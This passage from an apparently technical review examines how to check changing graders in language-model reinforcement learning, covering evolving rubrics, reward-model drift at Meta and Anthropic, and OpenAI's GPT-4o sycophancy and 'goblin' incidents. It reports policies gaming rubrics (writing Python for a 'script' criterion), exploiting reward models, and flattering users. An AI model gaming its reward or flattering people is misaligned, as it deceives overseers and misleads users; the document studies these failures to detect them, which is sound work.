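Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubric*, combine three tests that need no labels. As in RACE, one model writes both answers and rubrics. For each prompt it writes eight answers and four candidate sets of criteria, which the method tests as follows:

- Validity: a frozen copy of the untrained model rejects criteria that contain errors, demand something the prompt doesn't support or repeat existing criteria.
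- Variance: a criterion counts as useful only if the eight answers don't all receive the same score on it.
- Agreement: the scores from each set should correlate with the average scores from the other sets.

All three contribute to the reward for writing rubrics. Criteria from the set with the highest agreement can be added to a stored list for that prompt, and criteria that every answer satisfies are removed from the list.

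Removing one test at a time shows that variance and agreement are not enough. When the validity check was removed, three annotators found that 75 of 192 stored criteria (39%) were invalid, compared with 8 of 157 (5%) when it was in place. Factual conflicts alone made up 16% of the 192. The process still rewarded variance and agreement, but a false criterion can separate answers very well, and four sets written by the same model can all contain the same error.

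The damage was visible on only one of two medical benchmarks:

| | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 34.2 | 49.3 |
| Fixed rubrics | 38.9 | 53.0 |
| *EvoRubric* without the validity check | 43.1 | 47.8 |
| *EvoRubric* | 45.1 | 53.8 |

The run without the check appeared to succeed on HealthBench, which also supplied the training prompts, but it ended with a lower score than the untrained model on LLMEval-Med. A team that tested only on held-out prompts from its training source would have missed the harm.

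Guan and colleagues also plot scores under the original rubrics, which stay fixed while new criteria are added and removed. Unlike the average training reward, these scores are comparable across training steps. But the original rubrics are also part of the training reward, and the same judge applies them, so the scores could keep rising while the policy exploits them. The final benchmarks are less vulnerable to this because a judge from a different model family scores them.

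### A fixed reference answer

*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the highest-scoring answer, because training reinforces it most and any exploit is likely to appear there first. GPT-4.1 wrote a reference answer in advance for each of 9,000 training prompts. At every step, a judge compares the policy's top-scoring answer with this reference on each criterion the answer satisfied.

If the policy's answer met a criterion by a trick, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a prohibition. Breaking a prohibition reduces the whole reward to zero. One prompt asked for a sports broadcast script, but the rubric checked only that the output was a script, and the policy wrote Python code. The reference answer showed which kind of script was meant, and the revised rubric excluded programming scripts. If the judge finds no trick, it turns the most important difference in quality between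 the two answers into a sharper criterion. That difference can favour either answer, so the reference doesn't set an upper limit.

The judge detects tricks much more reliably when it has the reference. Two stronger models both agreed with its decisions in 95.2% of cases with the reference and 65.3% without it. Human annotators who reviewed 200 cases agreed with 99.1% of its decisions with the reference and 67.1% without it. Revising rubrics without the reference could be worse than leaving them fixed. On InfoBench, a test of instruction following, a policy trained with unguided repairs scored 77.4, compared with 81.2 for fixed rubrics and 82.9 for repairs guided by the reference. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark, unguided repairs scored higher than fixed rubrics, so here too the choice of outside measure matters.

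*CARE* also gives a real example of the training score falling while the policy improved. Each step uses 96 prompts, so one pass through the data takes about 94 steps, and a revised rubric takes effect only when its prompt comes up again. The average reward dipped near steps 100 and 200, when the stricter rubrics from the previous pass took effect. Meanwhile, the policy's win rate against GPT-4.1 on 300 held-out prompts rose from 24% at step 100 to 35% at step 200 and 45% at step 300, averaged over three seeds.

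The timing suggests that revisions caused the dips, though damaged rubrics would have taken effect at the same moments. The win rate, rather than the timing, suggests that the revisions were useful. Scoring the same answers with the previous pass's rubrics would show how much of each dip came from stricter criteria.

GPT-4.1's answers guided the revisions during training, so the policy's win rate against GPT-4.1 could have risen simply because the policy was becoming more like it. Li and colleagues therefore used two other measures. The win rate against a Qwen model that was not used in training rose from 16% before training to 69% at step 300, and the InfoBench score rose from 74.8 to 84.0.

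These outside measures also showed that one revision process eventually failed. When the researchers sharpened the criteria but made no repairs, the win rate rose quickly, peaked around step 200 and then fell. They note that the curve can't show whether the original criteria or the added ones caused the decline.

### Revising can be worse than leaving the rubric alone

Each of these papers compares its own method with rivals, and each includes a rival with changing rubrics that did worse than fixed rubrics on at least one measure:

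| Comparison in | Measure | Fixed rubrics | Changing rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RARE* | Quality of video scripts | 72.0 | 70.4 |
| *EvoRS* | Role-play | 60.0 | 59.6 |
| *CARE* | InfoBench | 83.3 | 80.4 |
| *EvoRubric* | LLMEval-Med | 53.0 | 51.7 |
| RACE | Eight benchmarks | 71.0 | 68.6 |

Some of the differences are small, and researchers may tune a rival's method less carefully than their own. In the last row, the fixed rubrics also came from a much stronger model than the changing ones. Even so, developers can't assume that regular revision does no harm.

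Comparing finished runs also doesn't show whether a particular revision helped. A run may contain thousands of revisions, and its final score combines the effects of all of them, so the score can look good even if half help and half do harm. Measuring the effect of one revision requires a different experiment.

### Two runs from one checkpoint

In one *RARE* experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B to write video scripts, with separate runs for 2D animation, 3D and stop-motion animation, and live action. All prompts for one type shared a rubric of six criteria. GPT-5.4 revised the rubric from time to time after reading 12 to 16 scripts that represented different prompts and score levels.

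The test for accepting such a revision is weak. The judge rescores the same scripts with the new rubric. The new scores must not all be the same, and their average must be within 0.35 of the old average on a scale from 0 to 1. A rubric could pass even if it ranked the scripts in exactly the wrong order.

To find out whether a revision actually helped, the *RARE* researchers took the first accepted revision for each type of video and split the run in two:

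1. They saved the policy just before the revision took effect, together with the state of the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule, the random number generator and the order of the training data.
2. They continued one copy with the old rubric and the other with the revised rubric, for 20 steps each. Neither rubric changed again during that time.
3. Before the split and after every five steps, each copy wrote a script for every prompt in the test set, which contains 596 prompts across the three types.
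4. GPT-5.4 scored the scripts on twelve fixed metrics, such as causal logic and pacing. Neither training rubric played any part in these scores.

The splits came at steps 22, 18 and 16. Five steps after the split, the copies trained on the revised rubrics were ahead by an average of 0.12 points out of 100. Twenty steps after the split, they were ahead by 0.79 points on average and led for all three types.

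The value of the revision is the difference between the two copies at the same step:

effect = outside score with the revised rubric − outside score with the old rubric

In a hypothetical example, a policy scores 70.0 on the outside metrics before a revision and 72.5 twenty steps later. If a copy trained on the old rubric for the same twenty steps reaches 71.7, the revision added only 0.8 of the 2.5-point gain. If the copy reaches 73.5, the revision lowered the score by 1 point, even though every curve in the log was rising.

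Training scores alone can't show whether revising the rubric improved the policy. In a branch experiment, one copy of the policy trains on the old rubric and another on the new one, so their average rewards aren't comparable. In a single run that continues through the revision, the reward curve mixes the change of rubric with the policy's progress. Scoring a fixed set of answers with both rubrics isolates the change of rubric, but it doesn't show how the policy responds. A new criterion may rank existing answers sensibly and still have a loophole that the policy finds within ten steps. The branch experiment would detect that, provided that metrics outside the training reward penalise the result.

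The branch experiment also works when the revision is meant to change how answers are ranked, a case where rank consistency and old labels are of little use. It needs only an outside measure that reflects what the developers now want. If they revise a rubric to reward something the measure doesn't cover, such as a house style, the two copies may score the same even though the revision worked.

### How far to trust the branch result

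A lead of 0.79 points is small compared with the likely noise. Each evaluation uses one script per prompt. Assuming that individual scripts' scores vary by 15 points, the difference between two averages over 596 scripts has a standard error of about 0.9 points, although comparing the copies prompt by prompt would reduce it. If the revisions had no effect, the revised rubric would still lead in all three types by chance one time in eight.

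The lead grew over time, as it would if the effect were real, but two training runs also drift apart by chance once anything differs between them. It would help to add a control with two copies that both keep the old rubric and differ only in their random seed. The gap between those copies would estimate how much drift to expect from chance alone.

GPT-5.4 wrote the revised rubrics and also scored the outside metrics. If it is biased toward certain plots or phrases, its revisions could train the policy to produce them, and it would then score the result as an improvement. Having a different model or people score the scripts from both copies would test this without further training.

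*RARE* does include a human comparison for a second version of its method, which gives each prompt its own rubric and replaces individual criteria. Five doctoral students compared 60 pairs of scripts, each with one script from this version and one from a run with fixed rubrics. They preferred the script from the revised rubrics in 38 pairs and the one from the fixed rubrics in 13. This result makes it less likely that the gains exist only in GPT-5.4's judgement, but it doesn't validate the shared rubrics in the branch experiment.

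The early timing of the splits may also have favoured revision. They came within about the first fifth of runs that last 94 to 132 steps, when the policy was changing quickly and the rubric had never been revised. A fourth or fifth revision might help less or do harm.

Testing every revision this way would roughly double the training, because full runs with shared rubrics contain five revisions and training a temporary 20-step copy for each would add 100 steps. Developers could reserve the experiment for major revisions or for those where checks that need less compute give conflicting results.

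### Why rescoring the same answers exaggerates the benefit

The version of *RARE* with a separate rubric for each prompt shows why the simpler checks need care. It replaces up to three criteria at a time, and only ones on which all eight scripts received full marks. The judge then rescores the same eight scripts. In 78% of 3,336 such revisions, the new criteria separated scripts that had tied under the old ones.

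The comparison is biased towards the new criteria, because the method chose the old ones for having failed to separate exactly these scripts. With another eight scripts, some of the old criteria would have worked. To check this, the researchers sampled new scripts for 939 prompts and scored them with both the replaced criteria and their replacements:

| Share of events in which at least one script lost marks | Old criteria | New criteria |
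|---|---|---|
| Scripts that triggered the replacement | 0% | 73% |
| New scripts, end of first pass | 44% | 53% |
| New scripts, end of training | 34% | 43% |

On new scripts, the replacement criteria still reveal differences more often than the old ones, but their advantage shrinks from 73 percentage points to about 9. Many of the old criteria had not really stopped working.

Eight answers give only an estimate of whether a criterion is saturated. When the researchers drew random subsets of the rescored scripts, 13% of the four-script subsets and 5% of the six-script subsets showed a false ceiling. A team that wants to retire a criterion could wait until scores on it have reached the ceiling on two separate visits to the prompt.

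The data on new scripts also show that the policy kept meeting most of the old criteria after they were removed. Scripts earned 94% of the marks available under those criteria at the end of the first pass and 96% at the end of training. Developers can run this check with little effort by saving retired criteria and occasionally scoring new answers with them. It could catch a common kind of harm, in which a policy abandons a requirement once its criterion disappears.

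### Graders that train alongside the policy

Reward models can also change throughout a run, and how developers can check them depends on where their training data come from. In *Cooper*, the rule that picks correct answers for the reward model's training never changes, so it can serve as a reference. Developers could hold out some of the training pairs and test every version of the reward model on them. They could also use the same rule to find wrong answers from the current policy, which would make a harder and more relevant test than the wrong answers that *Cooper*'s assistant model writes.

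Preference data come with no such rule, and a reward model refitted to new preferences can learn a shortcut. Suppose the longer answer wins in 70% of the new pairs. A reward model that always scores the longer answer higher would get 70% of held-out pairs from the same batch right. It would beat a frozen reward model that scores content and gets 65% right, even though it is the worse grader. Splitting the test pairs by whether the longer answer won reveals the problem, because the length-based model gets 100% right on the pairs where it did and 0% on the rest. A refitted model that gains on the first group and loses on the second has probably learned to reward length, and a policy trained on it will write longer answers.

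In RACE and *EvoRubric*, the policy and the rubric writer share the same weights, so every update to one also changes the other. Guan and colleagues ran a version that never trained rubric writing directly. Its rubrics could still change as the policy learned, and it scored 41.6 on HealthBench instead of 45.1. Past versions of such a grader are still easy to recover because the judge is frozen and a rubric is only text. If developers save each rubric with the scores it produced, they can later apply any old version to new answers.

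### Curricula that keep the average flat

Some pipelines adjust the tasks to keep the policy's success rate near a target or within a range, as *RLVE* and *RLAnything* do in different ways. The average reward then stays roughly flat by design, so it can't show whether the policy is improving or the grader is failing.

In an invented example, a curriculum keeps the share of accepted answers at 50%:

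| What happened | How difficulty changes | Accepted answers | Answers that are really correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy improves | Rises | 50% | 50% |
| The checker starts rejecting a third of correct answers | Falls | 50% | 75% |
| The checker starts accepting a fifth of wrong answers | Rises | 50% | 37.5% |

Developers should log the difficulty level because it shows changes that the average reward no longer shows. But difficulty rises both when the policy improves and when the checker becomes too generous. Developers can tell these cases apart by testing the policy on a fixed set of held-out problems whose difficulty stays the same, with a separate, unchanged checker marking the answers. Accuracy on those problems would rise if the policy were improving, but would not show the same improvement if the training checker had become too generous.

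The same caution applies to other quantities that are adjusted toward a target. RACE adjusts its filter to keep the share of skipped groups near 20%, so a steady share would be weak evidence about the rubrics. In practice, the filter could not get the share down to 20% because it always skips groups with zero variance, and those alone made up 24.5% of all groups.

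## Records from production training pipelines

Companies that train models for products usually change several things at once. A new chatbot version can combine a retrained reward model, new conversation data, a different mix of prompts and new features. Developers usually evaluate it with an A/B test, which gives the new version to randomly chosen users while others keep the old one. In the search-ranking system described in *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026), one such test covers so many changes that the team can't attribute the result to any single one. Production records are therefore weak evidence about causes, but they let developers compare a grader's scores with how real users behave, which simulations can't do.

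### Four reward models and four batches of data

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually detailed record from Meta of 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team wanted to increase engagement, which it measured by breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of periods in which a user engages, and depth is the average amount of activity among users who engage at all.

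The team used a form of iterated RLHF. Annotators read finished conversations and chose the more engaging of two candidate last responses, and each new reward model learned from all the pairs collected so far. The table shows how often four successive reward models agreed with the annotators on pairs from four batches, all from 2024.

| Latest batch in the reward model's training data | Pairs from 23 September | Pairs from 18 October | Pairs from 18 November | Pairs from 29 December |
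|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 0.725 | 0.572 | 0.558 | 0.575 |
| October | 0.715 | 0.721 | 0.557 | 0.555 |
| November | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.725 | 0.619 |
| December | 0.742 | 0.735 | 0.754 | 0.742 |

Each column uses a fixed set of pairs. In the first column, accuracy rises from 0.725 to 0.742 over three rounds of retraining, so the newer models did not get worse at ordering the old pairs.

The figures above the diagonal are each model's scores on batches collected after its training data. They range from 0.555 to 0.619, where guessing would give 0.5. The corresponding range is 0.500 to 0.546 on a second kind of data, for which annotators chatted with a character and chose between two responses at every turn. The September model scored 0.725 on September pairs, so a team that tested it only on those pairs would not have seen that it did worse on later ones.

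The last column shows whether the later pairs were harder or the grader was out of date, which a single row can't show. Singh and colleagues separated these two explanations by retraining their judges. The November model ordered 61.9% of the December pairs correctly and the December model 74.2%, so the pairs were not too hard to learn. But newer data did not always help with the following month. Adding the October batch left accuracy on the November pairs unchanged and lowered it by 2 points on the December pairs.

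Nie and colleagues also report that accuracy on all the batches together rose from 0.652 to 0.746, and take this as evidence that the reward models kept improving. But the earlier models had not been trained on some of those batches, so accuracy would rise even if each model learned only about its own batches.

### What the table leaves open

Nie and colleagues kept the conversations used for offline evaluation separate from those used for training, but they don't explicitly say that the pairs behind this table were held out. Overlap can't have affected the figures above the diagonal, because those batches came later. The other figures could be too high if some test pairs were also in the training data. Large-scale reuse seems unlikely, because a model with 70 billion parameters that had memorised its test pairs would probably score well above 0.74.

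Even properly held-out pairs can make a reward model look better than it is if the model has learned a shortcut from the same batch. Meta's response pairs came from a pool of policies and from prompts that rewrote existing responses, so a reward model could have learned to recognise the style of whichever source was usually preferred that month. That would produce the pattern in the table.

A change of standard is a less likely explanation, because Meta kept its annotation guidelines nearly constant and adjusted them only when the product required it. But the team did adjust them to curb emojis after version 12 came out in late November, so some of the December pairs may reflect a new standard. The December model still ordered the older pairs as well as its predecessors had, which suggests that any change in standard reversed few of the old preferences.

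Noisy labels can also hide differences between graders. In a separate experiment, three annotators judged each pair, and the researchers compared trained reward models with an untrained baseline:

| Test labels | Baseline | Trained reward models |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator's choice | 59.0% | 58.9–60.2% |
| Pairs on which all three agreed | 66.8% | 70.6–71.0% |

Training seems to have barely improved the grader when measured on single labels, but the gain on unanimous pairs is about 4 points. Unanimous pairs are easier, so the higher accuracy on them doesn't describe how the grader performs on ordinary responses. However, unanimous pairs are the more sensitive test for comparing two versions of a grader.

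### Anthropic's falling accuracy in 2022

An earlier record from Anthropic corresponds to a single row of Meta's table. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, updated their reward models and policies roughly once a week for about five weeks. They then tested their final reward model on answers from three sources:

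| Source of the answers | Helpfulness pairs collected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 44,000 | 74% |
| Initial model, with an early reward model picking the best of several answers (most often 16) | 52,000 | 70% |
| Policies trained with RLHF | 22,000 | 67% |

Bai and colleagues concluded that better answers are harder to tell apart. They found this encouraging because it meant the new data covered a range of quality that the old data had missed.

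That reading is plausible but does not follow from the three figures alone. The reward model had also been trained on the fewest examples of the third kind, and Bai and colleagues name a shortage of high-quality examples as one reason accuracy falls among high-scoring answers. They also warn that their pool of crowdworkers changed during the project, so the labels may have changed along with the answers. Testing the earlier reward models on the same three sets would have shown how much of the lost accuracy retraining could recover.

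Data from Meta's Llama 2 project support the idea that comparisons get harder. Over 14 weekly batches, annotators marked a growing share of pairs as negligibly different or said they were unsure. Because people also found the choices harder, a fall in a reward model's accuracy over those weeks would not by itself have indicated a fault in the model.

A controlled comparison gives better evidence that the fresh data helped. Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on about 44,000 pairs from the initial model and another on an equally large mixture of all three sources, then trained a policy on each. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained on the mixture's reward model. The two policy runs used partly different training prompts, so the reward model may not account for all of that preference.

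### Version 12

Before releasing a version, Meta calculates a *win rate*, the share of prompts on which a reward model scores the new version's response above the previous version's. It calculates separate win rates for internal test conversations and for conversations with users. The next table compares the win rates with the results of the A/B tests after the public launch.

| Version | Win rate, internal | Win rate, user | Breadth | Depth |
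|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 49.7% | 52.2% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 59.4% | 53.6% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 65.8% | 63.7% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 63.7% | 66.5% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 43.7% | 70.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 57.3% | 58.8% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 57.3% | 68.1% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 50.3% | 55.7% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the highest user win rate, but users who chatted with it chatted less than before. The 95% interval for the change in depth runs from −5.6% to −0.2%, so the loss is only just distinguishable from zero. The contrast with the win rate is clearer, because a policy that really was better on 70.7% of prompts should have produced a gain.

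Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overoptimisation and regard the low internal win rate as the warning. However, in one chart's caption they attribute the two win rates to reward models trained on internal and on user traffic, while in the main text they describe win rates on the two kinds of traffic. If there were two reward models, they gave conflicting results for the same policy, and at least one was wrong. If there was only one, both win rates could have been right, because version 12 may have got better at one kind of conversation and worse at the other.

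Meta also trains a pairwise reward model, which compares two responses directly and picks the better one, and uses it as a safeguard against exploitation of the main reward model. The pairwise model did not reveal a problem with version 12, giving it a win rate of 66.8% on user traffic. The two models differ in design but were trained on the same preference data, so they could easily share the same mistakes.

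The reward may also have changed on purpose. Meta trained smaller models to predict user behaviour, such as whether someone would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. Nie and colleagues found these predictions unsuitable as a direct reward, and they cite version 12 as a reason for using them only to help select training examples. They don't say what version 12's reward contained, but the passage implies that it used these predictions directly.

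The predictions had known flaws. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the clarifying question before it, so the model learned to prefer long answers over clarifying questions. Many thumbs-up came at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes, which taught the model to favour flattery. It could also use the topic as a shortcut, because some uses of the product attract far more positive reactions than others. The predicted signals agreed closely with the main reward model and rose from version 7 to version 12, so the team could not have relied on them for a warning either.

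### A limit of 65%

After version 12, Meta adopted a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, ideally around 60%, and that a large gap between the internal and user figures should prompt an investigation. The aim is to stop training before the policy produces responses that the reward model can't score reliably.

The 65% limit is a rule of thumb, and Meta's figures don't fit it well. Versions 11 and 14 had user win rates of 66.5% and 68.1%, and they produced the two largest gains in breadth. Version 14 exceeded the limit after Meta had adopted it, although Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 respected it. Elsewhere they mention a cap of 70%. Apart from version 12, versions with higher user win rates generally had larger gains in breadth. A strict 65% limit would have held back the two best releases as well as the bad release, version 12.

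The gap between the two win rates separates version 12 more clearly, since it was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for any other version. But with only one failure on record, any threshold between 11 and 27 would fit the data equally well.

Another problem with any fixed limit on the win rate is that the win rate depends on the previous version as well as the grader. A real improvement on a weak predecessor can produce a win rate of 75%. Meta also keeps retraining its reward models, so a 65% win rate may not mean the same thing under one reward model as under the next.

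The engagement figures are an imperfect reference too. Version 9 introduced image generation, which raised breadth by 1.7% when tested on its own, about as much as the whole version gained. Reward models that score text would not capture such an effect. Engagement is also just the goal Meta chose, and a response that keeps someone chatting isn't necessarily good for that person.

### When separately trained reward models disagree

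In 2022, Bai and colleagues studied disagreement between reward models. They split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. One scored the policy during training, and the other only evaluated it. To align the zero points, the researchers subtracted each model's average score on a fixed set of several thousand samples from its scores.

The two models' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher average scores than the other, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to the first half of the data. Neither model changed during the run, so a revision of the grader can't explain the widening gap.

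Automated email writing produced a similar pattern. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026), a deployed system refined marketing emails over several rounds. The paper compares an in-sample reward model with one trained on a held-out part of the data. These are their average gains over the first drafts:

| Round of refinement | In-sample reward model | Held-out reward model |
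|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.355 |
| 2 | 0.330 | 0.221 |
| 3 | 0.277 | 0.160 |

Both reward models scored the first round as an improvement. The in-sample model scored the second round as a slight further gain, while the other scored it as a clear loss, so a team with only the in-sample model would have stopped a round too late. No language model was trained on these scores, so repeated selection and rewriting were apparently enough to make the two reward models diverge.

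Disagreement between models trained on two halves of the same dataset is a useful warning that needs no new human labels. Agreement is weaker evidence because, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge, both models can have the same flaws.

Meta used more varied checks for Llama 2 in 2023. At each iteration, the team chose among candidate policies using its latest reward models, which was cheap and fast. It also scored the policies with a more general reward model trained on public preference data, and saw no divergence. For comparisons with ChatGPT, it added GPT-4 as a second judge because its own reward models might be biased towards its own policies. Llama 2's margin was smaller under GPT-4, but the final version still won more than 60% of comparisons.

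Human evaluators rated the largest Llama 2 chat model less favorably than GPT-4 did. On more than 4,000 prompts, they preferred it to ChatGPT 36% of the time and called 31.5% of comparisons ties, so it won about 53% of the comparisons that weren't ties. GPT-4 judged different prompts, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

By reading the outputs, the Llama 2 team found that the third RLHF version had become worse at writing rhyming poems, although the policies had been improving overall. The team had trained that version only on answers from the previous one, and fixed the problem by adding the best answers from all earlier versions. A reward averaged over all prompts can easily hide a loss in one narrow skill.

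### Shifts that begin outside the grader

Bai and colleagues also found that an apparent grader failure can partly be a change in what the grader scores. During their training runs, the reward model predicted much larger improvements than crowdworkers reported. The predictions came from evaluations in which the policy wrote only the last response in a conversation that other models had begun, while crowdworkers compared policies that wrote every turn.

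To see how much this mattered, the researchers applied the same reward model to the crowdworkers' own conversations, which removed a significant part of the discrepancy. Replacing the scores with simple choices between the two responses made little further difference. The remaining discrepancy may reflect real errors by the reward model.

Prompts can also cause habits that developers would naturally blame on the grader. Nie and colleagues at Meta removed all emojis from responses before the reward model scored them, so that emojis could not affect the reward directly. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the policy imitating the style of earlier turns in the conversation, and conclude that developers have to clean the training prompts as well as the reward model.

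Meta's pipeline also shows that ignoring differences in zero point between prompts can skew prompt selection. The team first looked for difficult prompts by selecting those with low average reward scores. Long conversations scored systematically lower regardless of response quality, so this method selected four times too many role-play and romantic prompts. The team now looks for prompts whose responses vary widely in score. A pipeline that retrains its reward model and selects prompts by average score could therefore change its task mix without anyone intending it.

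The software that delivers the scores can also fail. *Quality Over Clicks* (2026) reports that about 1.8% of requests to the reward model failed during a reinforcement learning run for an online shop's search suggestions. The system retries a failed request up to three times, then assigns a score of 0, which the paper calls neutral. But 0 is neutral only if ordinary answers score around 0. If seven answers in a GRPO group scored 0.8 and an outage gave the eighth a 0, that answer's advantage would be −2.65, however good it was. Marking these scores in the log would keep people from mistaking an outage for a stricter grader.

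### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company changed the training reward for GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, in an update that finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that the updated model went too far in pleasing users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI began a full rollback the next day.

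The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed one change at a time, so it remains unclear how much the feedback signal contributed to the sycophancy.

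A new signal can reverse the order of two answers even if no existing component gets worse. In this invented example, only the weights change:

| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| User feedback signal | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Combined, weighted 80 to 20 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Combined, weighted 60 to 40 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

An anchor test of the main signal alone would pass before and after the change, so developers would have to score the anchors with the combined reward to see the reversal.

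OpenAI had several checks in place, and most of them missed the problem:

- The offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. None of the evaluations required for deployment measured sycophancy.
- In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but sycophancy was not on the list of things they were testing for.

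OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' unease, so it released the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor check on this revision because OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among their measures, and the revision had added the same kind of rating to the reward. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, a policy trained on those ratings will do well in a test that counts them. Meta's engagement tests did expose version 12, even though its reward probably included predictions of user behaviour. User data can therefore still reveal a bad revision if they measure something the policy hasn't learned to exploit.

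Since then, OpenAI has promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and give more weight to hands-on testing.

### A reward for goblins

A year later, OpenAI traced a harmless but persistent habit to another training reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts that after GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. When staff checked for verbal tics, they found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. No evaluation score had dropped and no training metric had jumped.

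The first clue came from usage data, which showed that ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often as other responses.

OpenAI then compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. Because both groups answered the same tasks, differences between tasks can't explain the result. But the outputs with these words may also have been more playful in other ways, which this reward was meant to encourage. Deleting the words from those outputs and scoring them again would have isolated the words' effect.

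The habit also spread beyond the setting in which training had rewarded it. Mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it. OpenAI suggests that some of these outputs then became training examples for later models and strengthened the habit. Checking only Nerdy responses would have missed much of the problem.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training when the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the personality, but it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool's prompt to suppress the mentions. Developers who see such a habit in a current model therefore need to check earlier rewards and training data as well as the current grader.
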